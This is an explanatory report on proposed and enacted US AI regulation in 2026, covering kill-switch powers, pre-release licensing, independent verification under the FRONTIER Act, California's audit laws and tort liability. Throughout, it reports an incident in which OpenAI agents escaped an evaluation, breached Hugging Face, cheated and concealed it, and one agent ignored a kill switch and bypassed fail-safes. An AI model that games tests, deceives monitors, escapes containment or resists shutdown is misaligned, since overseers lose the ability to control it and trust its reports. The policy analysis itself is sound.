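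Covered companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down entirely. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". If the secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determined that an incident had occurred, the department could order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to a complete shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines would run up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions.

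In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, however, the government could use the power only after an incident, so it could not stop a release because of a worrying test. The text also covers incidents that hurt nobody. Unintended conduct qualifies if it kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage, but so does a model hiding one of its actions from a monitoring system. A coding agent that cheated on a customer's task and concealed it might therefore qualify, although a shutdown would hardly be proportionate.

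The definition also may not cover the Hugging Face breach. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left their environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not set that condition for "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a decent argument that the law did not apply. The bill's drafting date is 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the breach, which may explain the gap.

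A kill switch can also fail. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent did not respond to a kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes before staff stopped it manually. The bill would require a shutdown capability, but the standards Homeland Security would publish for it would be voluntary. And if a company has published a model's weights, it can't switch off the copies on other people's computers. The bill only tells the secretary to consider, when updating the definitions, how companies make weights available.

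### Permission before release

Licensing would require developers to get permission before releasing a model, whereas the measures described so far leave them free to release it until the government finds a reason to object. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework would have covered companies building sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. An independent oversight body would have had the power to audit companies that applied for a licence. The framework made the licence conditional on programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment and reporting incidents, but it set no minimum score for models and did not specify fines or appeals.

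Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October 2026 that would require approval of the model itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, would write measurable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Developers should not release covered models until an independent audit confirms that the models meet those standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Systems that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls would get closer review. The framework is a set of principles, so a bill would still have to specify which models are covered, the penalties and the appeals process.

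The libertarian Cato Institute liked the reliance on NIST because NIST usually develops voluntary guidance with industry. Cato's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* contrasts this with prescriptive rules that laboratories must follow before they can build frontier models. But Cantwell calls for "enforceable" standards and an audit before release. If Congress wrote those requirements into law, NIST's guidance would no longer be voluntary, even if NIST drafted it the same way.

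Cantwell chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025. In October, MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted that she could return as chair if Democrats won the Senate, and they have since won it. Her framework therefore probably matters more than its lack of bill text suggests. Crowell & Moring report that Sen. Mark Warner has also proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models.

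### The Sanders–Casar ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most powerful AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, companies building advanced AI would need a federal charter, as well as federal approval before releasing each advanced model. Regulators would have full access to the companies' systems, staff and facilities. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, violators of the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction. Sanders said he modelled the penalties on laws against the unlawful development of nuclear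 weapons.

Because the penalties are so severe, the definition of superintelligence matters a great deal. Scripps News reports that the term means an AI system that outperforms people at most mental tasks, or one that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Crowell & Moring lists other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. OpenAI's agents have already done the latter. If that criterion alone were enough, the ban would apply to existing systems. If a system had to meet all the criteria, developers and prosecutors could argue for years about whether any model did.

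Casar also wants to ban models that try to escape human oversight or deceive people, but occasional deception is hard to rule out in a model that answers millions of questions. The pause would last until the department had hired its staff. A president who opposed the law could therefore prolong the pause by not hiring, and one who wanted it to end quickly could declare an inadequate department fully staffed.

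### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of licensing often compare AI with medicines, airliners and nuclear power stations, which all need government approval. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that approval before sale is un-American or unworkable in principle, but it is less useful for designing AI regulation, because regulators in those industries know much better what to measure than AI regulators do.

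A drug company has to show the Food and Drug Administration, through controlled trials, that its product is safe and effective for a stated use. Researchers choose in advance which outcome to measure, and compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. For airliners, Federal Aviation Administration guidance treats a catastrophic failure as acceptable only if engineers expect it less than about once per billion flight hours. They can estimate this from the failure rates of individual parts and from decades of accident investigations. Nuclear engineers make similar calculations about pumps and valves.

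Nobody can produce a comparable number for a frontier model. Its developers don't assemble it from parts with known failure rates, and there have been too few serious incidents to estimate how often a given kind of model will cause one. A general-purpose model also has no single stated use to test. After release, users can connect it to new tools or let it reason for longer, and either change can give it abilities that the testers didn't see. Perhaps most importantly, unlike a drug in a clinical trial, a model can cheat on its evaluation, as OpenAI's agents did.

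Supporters can partly defend regulating before testing methods are mature by pointing to earlier cases. American regulators licensed commercial reactors for well over a decade before the first full study of accident probabilities appeared in 1975. In the meantime, they relied on containment buildings, large safety margins and distance from cities. In 1962, Congress required proof that drugs work, which helped make good trials normal. Waiting for mature methods before regulating may therefore delay them considerably. But engineers could inspect containment buildings, and the nearest equivalent for AI is the secure test environment, which failed at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

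### What tests can support

If testers get a model to carry out a serious cyberattack, the government has a good reason to demand better safeguards. If they can't, the model may be incapable of it, the testers may have run out of time or skill, or the model may have held back. A law that treats this second result as proof of safety and permits release would give false assurance, which is a risk in any approval system. This is an argument for the Hawley–Blumenthal approach of collecting results first, and for letting officials block a model that fails.

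The problem may be getting worse. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they behave as they do.

If developers know the test questions, they can train a model to do well on them without making it safer, so both the executive order and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill use classified tests. But a company can hardly challenge a decision in court if it can't see the test it failed. A workable law could state which dangers models are tested for and what level counts as a failure, keep the specific tasks secret, and let a judge with security clearance examine them in a dispute.

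Any of these proposals would require people who know how to test frontier models, and the government has few of them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department three months to start testing, with no new money, and calls for red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that much of the government's technical expertise is in CAISI and other parts of NIST, which belong to the Commerce Department. The bill would use independent assessors where feasible and have the energy secretary tell Congress what further funding or offices are needed. Cantwell would also use independent experts. Sanders and Casar would staff an entire department before allowing development to resume.

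### Delay, and models that stay inside the company

Opponents of mandatory approval worry most about delay, since Chinese developers would not have to wait. Thune replied in September that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". That is too optimistic, because any real power to block releases will sometimes delay a harmless model. Moran argued more modestly for the kill switch bill, saying that AI will keep advancing "and it should", in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Casar said, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." That addresses fears about existing products, but his bill is meant to stop the development of more powerful ones.

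The length of the delay depends on the law's details. The executive order limits government access before release to 30 days. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no deadline for testing, although a developer could probably release a model while the tests continued. A short fixed deadline, after which the company could proceed unless a court blocked it, would address much of the objection. It would also pressure testers to finish before they understood the model.

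A test at release comes too late if the danger arises earlier. A company can use an unreleased model to write code or conduct AI research, and thieves can steal it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its bar on deployment would not stop a company from using a model internally. Officials could still demand materials for that model under the bill's testing programme. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover development and internal use, and the Sanders–Casar bill would also cover development.

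In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for more examination of models before internal and external deployment. They also wanted binding standards set by the government and independent audits of AI development itself. It is hard to decide when to begin, because a model changes throughout training and staff may start using early versions long before anyone plans a release. Regulators would have to set checkpoints during training or inspect the company continually, and either would give them a much larger role than approving finished products.

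## How would independent verification of AI developers work?

The FRONTIER Act would have licensed private organisations do much of the continuing inspection of AI developers. The largest developers would have to hire one, open their records and systems to it, and receive its written judgment at least twice a year. The government would get the same report at the same time, and would probably learn much that it can't find out now. The bill is weaker at making a company fix the problems the verifier finds.

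### Duties by size of developer

The bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives assigns duties by developer size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. The revenue and AI spending figures cover 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
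| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; send it summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) for continuing assessment |

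According to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the June discussion draft placed its frontier duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It would have required all of them to submit to outside verification. The July bill would require it only of much bigger companies, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly still qualify.

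All of these duties concern catastrophic risk. The bill's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, apply to a single incident in which a model does one of three things: gives help that isn't publicly available with a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition mostly excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a model helped a thousand unconnected fraudsters steal $2 million each, the $2 billion total probably wouldn't count as a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

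### The safety framework and the yearly audit

A "frontier AI framework" is a document a large developer publishes on how it manages catastrophic risk. It covers how the company sets danger thresholds and tests its models against them, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the weights, and responds to incidents. The company picks its own thresholds, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for the frameworks.

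In the yearly compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company did what it promised in its framework. Suppose a company promised to spend two weeks before each release testing whether its model can help with biological weapons. The auditor looks for records of the tests. If the company tested for two weeks, it passes on that point, even if two weeks is far too short. An IVO judges whether two weeks is enough, but only very large developers must hire one.

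Breaking its own framework could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, since a promise to do "appropriate" testing is hard to break. The minimum requirements could prevent some of this. They would be the main protection for companies in the middle tier, because no IVO would check the quality of those companies' frameworks.

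Incident reports are due much sooner than audits. A developer of any size would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The June draft allowed 15 days for ordinary reports, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

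### One cycle at an invented company

Oxbow AI, a hypothetical developer, has $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months. It clears both thresholds for the top tier, so it has to hire an IVO. Its deadline is 90 days after it first qualifies or one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with capacity to take clients, whichever is later. If the Under Secretary never licensed such an IVO, Oxbow would not have to hire one.

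Oxbow chooses its IVO, which can ask for unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems. Oxbow may impose security rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO examines models that Oxbow uses internally as well as those it sells. It decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. Suppose its first report finds that Oxbow's monitoring would miss an agent copying itself to an outside server.

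- On day 0 the IVO sends the report to Oxbow and the Under Secretary simultaneously, so Oxbow can't negotiate a softer version after seeing the official one.
- By day 14 Oxbow sends the IVO a written account of what it has done or will do about the monitoring.
- By day 21, assuming Oxbow used its full 14 days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- By day 30 Oxbow files a report with the Under Secretary that includes the IVO's main findings and its opinion. By the same day Oxbow must publish a summary of the original assessment and a redacted copy.

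The bill doesn't require Oxbow to publish the day-21 opinion, so the public could learn that the IVO had found a fault but not that it thought the repair was inadequate.

If the IVO learns something between reports that overturns an earlier finding, it must send a supplemental report within seven days, and a shorter version of the cycle follows. If it decides that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

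Suppose instead that the fault poses a serious but not imminent risk, and Oxbow replies that it will look into it next year. Oxbow has met its deadlines. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a filing or misleading the government, but lists none for leaving the fault uncorrected. It mentions "corrective action obligations" without specifying any. It also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Those rules might close the gap, but the requirement appears in a list of rules about licensing IVOs and may apply only to IVOs.

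Verification under this bill therefore differs from aviation certification. Oxbow doesn't need a favourable report before it releases a model, and it could release several models between reports.

### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. Normally the company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this step if there were no time for it.

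Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on Oxbow on 1 March. Oxbow must obey at once. It has ten days to request a hearing, where the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If Oxbow requests one on 11 March, the secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, after 45 days, so a decision on 10 April would leave five days to issue a final order. If the secretary misses the 15 April date, the government can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

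A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it indefinitely, but must make a new finding each time. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so Oxbow couldn't avoid it by training a near-copy. Fines can reach $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison.

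Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. Oxbow could lose up to 45 days of business without court review, and if the secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never rule on whether the facts supported it. After a final order, Oxbow could sue in the federal district court in Washington and appeal within 30 days of a judgment. The court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, which is hard for a company to prove. Suing would not automatically suspend the order. Anthropic's draft bill instead makes the government persuade a judge first.

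The bill defines imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm, a secretary could argue that the risk must be present but the catastrophe itself may be years away. A court might well reject this argument because it gives the word "imminent" almost no meaning. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, reads the bill more narrowly, as requiring the catastrophe itself to be imminent. It welcomed the bill but wants the government to have tools for making companies close gaps before that point. On Fathom's reading, the government has few powers between a verifier's recommendation and a shutdown.

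Emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit improvised action of the kind Anthropic experienced in June, although officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as espionage.

### What counts as acceptable risk

The IVO has to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

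A model can meet this standard even if its developer omits a safeguard worth far more than it costs. For example, a model might have expected benefits of $50 billion a year and a 1% annual chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people. At $13 million a life, roughly the value the US Department of Transportation uses to assess safety rules, the expected loss is $13 billion a year. The benefits are larger, so the mitigation is acceptable under the definition. Another safeguard that cost $100 million and cut the chance of the accident to 0.1% would reduce the expected loss by $11.7 billion a year, but the definition wouldn't require it because the model already passes.

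The definition also doesn't specify what to compare the benefits with. If three rivals sell a similar model, the public would lose much less than the total value of Oxbow's model if it were withdrawn. The definition doesn't distinguish between Oxbow's customers, who get most of the benefits, and bystanders, who may bear much of the risk. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patient who takes the drug usually gets both.

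A standard of no catastrophic risk would be worse, because no capable model could meet it. A better definition might keep the comparison and also require developers to adopt any further safeguard that costs much less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The Under Secretary could perhaps push IVOs toward this definition through the minimum requirements for assessments. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking authority as narrow, but those rules would determine much of what verification means in practice.

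### Thresholds that only go up

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for revenue, spending and training compute, but could not lower them. This makes some sense for the revenue and spending thresholds, because inflation gradually pushes smaller companies over a fixed dollar figure, and an official might want to offset that. Startups would also know that no agency could extend the law to them without a vote in Congress.

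A threshold that can only be raised makes much less sense for compute. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose the level that best captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, which the Under Secretary may not do. The review every two years is also limited to whether an increase is warranted. An official who wanted to weaken the law could raise the threshold to release companies from it, although the criteria would give opponents grounds for a lawsuit.

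### Immunity for verifiers

Nobody could sue a licensed IVO for carelessness if a model it assessed caused a catastrophe. The bill grants the IVO immunity under federal and state law from claims for loss arising from a catastrophic risk of any model it assessed while licensed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct.

That exception is very narrow. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A plaintiff would have to prove that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded an obvious and very great risk. The proof must be clear and convincing, which is more than civil cases usually require. An IVO that followed the bill and its regulations could not be guilty of wilful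 misconduct. Victims whose losses were purely financial would have no claim, so if an IVO deliberately hid a fault and the model then destroyed $5 billion of other companies' data without hurting anyone, those companies could not recover anything from the IVO.

There is good reason to give verifiers some protection from liability. A verifier might earn a few million dollars from a client whose model could do billions of dollars of damage. Few firms would take that work without immunity, and insurers might refuse to cover them. But a cap on damages, or immunity only for honest mistakes, would also solve this problem.

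The bill mainly relies on licensing instead. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fall short of acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This gives the IVO a strong reason to report problems, but it may also lead the IVO to report every conceivable problem to protect itself, which could make the important ones hard to spot. A penalty after a catastrophe is also a weak deterrent for a company that expects none in the next few years.

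The immunity does not cover developers. The FRONTIER Act does not give a developer safe harbour for a good report, so people harmed by its model could still sue the developer under existing law.

### An incident like the Hugging Face breach

The breach looks like "loss of control" of a frontier model, one of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it within 72 hours. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a company could argue that it never lost control of a model it was able to switch off. The other three kinds are unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and deception by the model.

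The agents' efforts to hide their cheating might count as deception, which covers a model that misleads its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The bill excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills, so that exclusion may not apply. It would be harder to meet the requirement that the deception show materially increased catastrophic risk. The 24-hour duty to contact law enforcement probably would not have applied because the breach posed no obvious risk of death or injury.

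The 72 hours start when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so they might have started long after the agents escaped. A company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that watches its agents closely. The IVO is supposed to correct this by criticising the monitoring, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident. The yearly auditor would check whether OpenAI had followed its own incident plan.

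An emergency order would have been harder to justify. Officials would have needed to show a risk of harm above the bill's thresholds, and the breach apparently caused far less harm than that. They could have argued that hundreds of agents able to break into one company might break into a hospital network next, which is plausible but would have been difficult to prove within a few days.

### Regulatory markets

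The idea of licensing private verifiers comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They proposed "regulatory markets" in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed the idea further in 2023. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. A government could instead decide which outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate and leave the inspection methods to the competing regulators. It would revoke the licences of regulators whose clients had too many accidents.

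The FRONTIER Act keeps the licences, the compulsory purchase and the choice among competing firms. It gives the private bodies less power, since an IVO can recommend changes but can't impose rules. The outcome it targets is also much harder to observe. A government can count car accidents every month, but the catastrophe that would reveal a careless AI verifier may never happen.

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that fixed rules can't keep up with AI, and that competing verifiers can improve their methods as long as they are held accountable for real-world outcomes. Fathom sponsored the bill that took the idea furthest in California.

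### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

Sen. Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in February 2025. Under the bill, the state attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025). The bill offered developers a form of safe harbour. If one of these organizations certified a model, the developer would have had a legal presumption in its favour in civil lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

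The final law, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 and which is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under an approved standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit about harm from AI. A developer can show a jury the audit, but the jury can still find the developer careless. Failing to follow an approved standard doesn't by itself make a company liable either.

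Lawmakers also removed much of the rest of the bill. As late as June 2026, it would have created a seven-member commission to write both minimum compliance standards and "advanced" safety standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law instead requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. It does not require anyone to hire an IVO or to get an IVO's approval before releasing a model, although the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* describes IVOs as able to test models before release.

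AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates the auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law must be registered. Auditors can't evaluate their own work or have a financial interest that would impair their independence. Nobody who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months can work on the audit. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

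Legislators removed one of the more useful safeguards in an earlier version of the bill, which would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only forbids the people conducting an audit from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in it, so an auditor could legally sign a favourable report and apply to the company a few days later. Auditors must also follow recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there may be few for catastrophic risk.

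California has therefore set up a supply of verifiers but does not yet require anyone to use them. In July the Assembly committee noted that the state had not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI. Illinois now has one for large frontier developers. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

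### When the audited company pays

California and the FRONTIER Act let AI developers choose and pay the organisations that assess them. A verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient, and evidence from other industries suggests this is a serious problem.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about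 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, they couldn't tell how much each one helped.

There is similar evidence from credit ratings. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the ratings that Standard & Poor's and Moody's gave the same bonds in the 1970s. When investors paid Standard & Poor's and bond issuers paid Moody's, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After it began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

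Competition may make this worse, which is a problem for the theory of regulatory markets. Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as the agency Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. AI verifiers might compete to find faults or to please developers. Another problem is that a single very large developer could supply most of an IVO's income.

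The FRONTIER Act does contain useful safeguards. The government gets the IVO's report directly. The Under Secretary can order a licensed IVO to reproduce another's findings, which resembles the rechecking in Gujarat. The Under Secretary must also write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing IVOs' sources of funding. Experience in financial auditing suggests that such supervision can help. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were open to inspection by the American audit regulator with those whose auditors worked in countries that kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

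But the bill leaves out the two changes that most directly addressed the conflict of interest in Gujarat, random assignment and payment from a common pool. It doesn't limit how long an IVO can serve one client or stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report. The bill itself forbids making a compliance auditor's pay depend on the result, but it leaves this to regulations for IVOs, even though their judgment matters more. California's SB 813 puts the ban in the statute. Congress could copy that sentence, collect fees from the developers, and let the Under Secretary assign the verifiers.

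### Verifying without settled tests

Even an honest IVO would have trouble doing the job, because no test can currently show that a frontier model is safe. Financial auditors work with accounting rules that took decades to develop, whereas an IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. The Under Secretary could issue the licence only after finding that every element of the IVO's plan was "adequate to ensure" acceptable mitigation in the models the IVO assessed.

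Nobody can meet that condition today if it is read literally. A strict Under Secretary might license no one, and then no developer would have to hire an IVO. A lenient one would license organisations whose methods can't support the promise, and the public might take an official licence as proof that they can. Lenient licensing seems more likely and more useful, as long as IVOs say candidly in their reports what they could not establish. The bill helps by requiring every report to describe limits on the IVO's access and on its ability to assess the developer. It also requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence when new technology makes an IVO's methods obsolete.

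Even without a conclusive safety test, an IVO can discover that a company's monitoring has gaps, that too many employees can copy the weights, or that managers overruled a safety team. This work is closer to what auditors in other fields already do. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it wasn't obvious which standards an outside tester should use and that the way to learn was to build a prototype. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory third-party testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's proposal would also have the evaluator publish its own review and remain mostly free to criticise the developer. The FRONTIER Act instead has the developer publish and redact the report, although the Under Secretary can review any redactions that look too broad.

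Cost could also compromise a verifier's independence. According to the article on McNerney's site, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free, and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This doesn't discredit METR's findings, but a verifier that needs the developer's money and models to examine the developer's agents is in a weak position if the developer becomes less cooperative. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to give IVOs the access they reasonably need, but it doesn't specify who pays for the computing.

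### Trahan's planned revisions

Rep. Sam Liccardo told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that both big developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead author, hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a larger package. LegiScan lists no action on the bill after its referral to committee in July.

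Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan has been reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes by the start of December. Her version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

The July text covers this only indirectly. The IVO and the quarterly summaries cover internal use only where it creates a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, and a model that doubles the speed of AI research may not fit any of the listed dangers. Requiring audits of such research would give the IVO a reason to examine it before a danger becomes obvious. Their effect would depend on what developers have to measure, since companies haven't yet agreed how to calculate how much of their research AI is doing.

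## Who pays under present law when an AI system causes harm?

Even without an AI statute, people harmed by an AI system can sue its developer under tort law, the mostly state-level rules on when one private party has to compensate another. They generally must prove that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. Judges have let several of these suits go forward, but the main rulings so far concern whether a claim is legally possible or which court should hear it, and none of them requires an AI developer to pay.

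The defendant usually starts by filing a motion to dismiss, which argues that the plaintiff would lose even if every fact she alleges were true. The judge assumes those facts are true when ruling on the motion. If it fails, the two sides exchange evidence and a jury may decide what happened, although most cases settle first.

### Duty and breach

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of damage the law compensates.

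Duty is often the easiest element of negligence to establish for someone who has suffered a physical injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a state law that makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". Florida has a similar rule, which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character and killed himself. Character Technologies argued that it had no special relationship with him. Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that Garcia didn't need to show one, because she had alleged that the company created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk.

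Breach is harder to prove, because the plaintiff has to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and there are few settled norms to compare these with. A developer's published safety plan would be useful evidence, but the most revealing records are usually inside the company, and a plaintiff may not see them until the case survives a motion to dismiss.

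Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances. If a self-driving car runs a red light, nobody needs to inspect its software to know that something went wrong. This works less well for a chatbot because the right reply is often unclear.

A plaintiff can't sue an AI system, because it is not a legal person. She also can't easily rely on the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' carelessness at work, because that rule requires a person who committed a wrong. She has to show that the company was at fault. California forbids a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets the company dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was to blame.

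### Causation and misuse

The plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that it was foreseeable enough to hold the defendant responsible. OpenAI has contested both in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given him detailed instructions. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT did not cause his death and that he had misused it, according to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It cited evidence that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11 and pointed to its terms of service, which prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide.

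Raine's history makes causation harder to prove, but it doesn't automatically defeat the claim, because a death can have several legal causes. The misuse argument looks weaker, because misuse is mainly a defence when the company could not have foreseen it. OpenAI's terms forbid these conversations, which suggests that it expected some users to have them.

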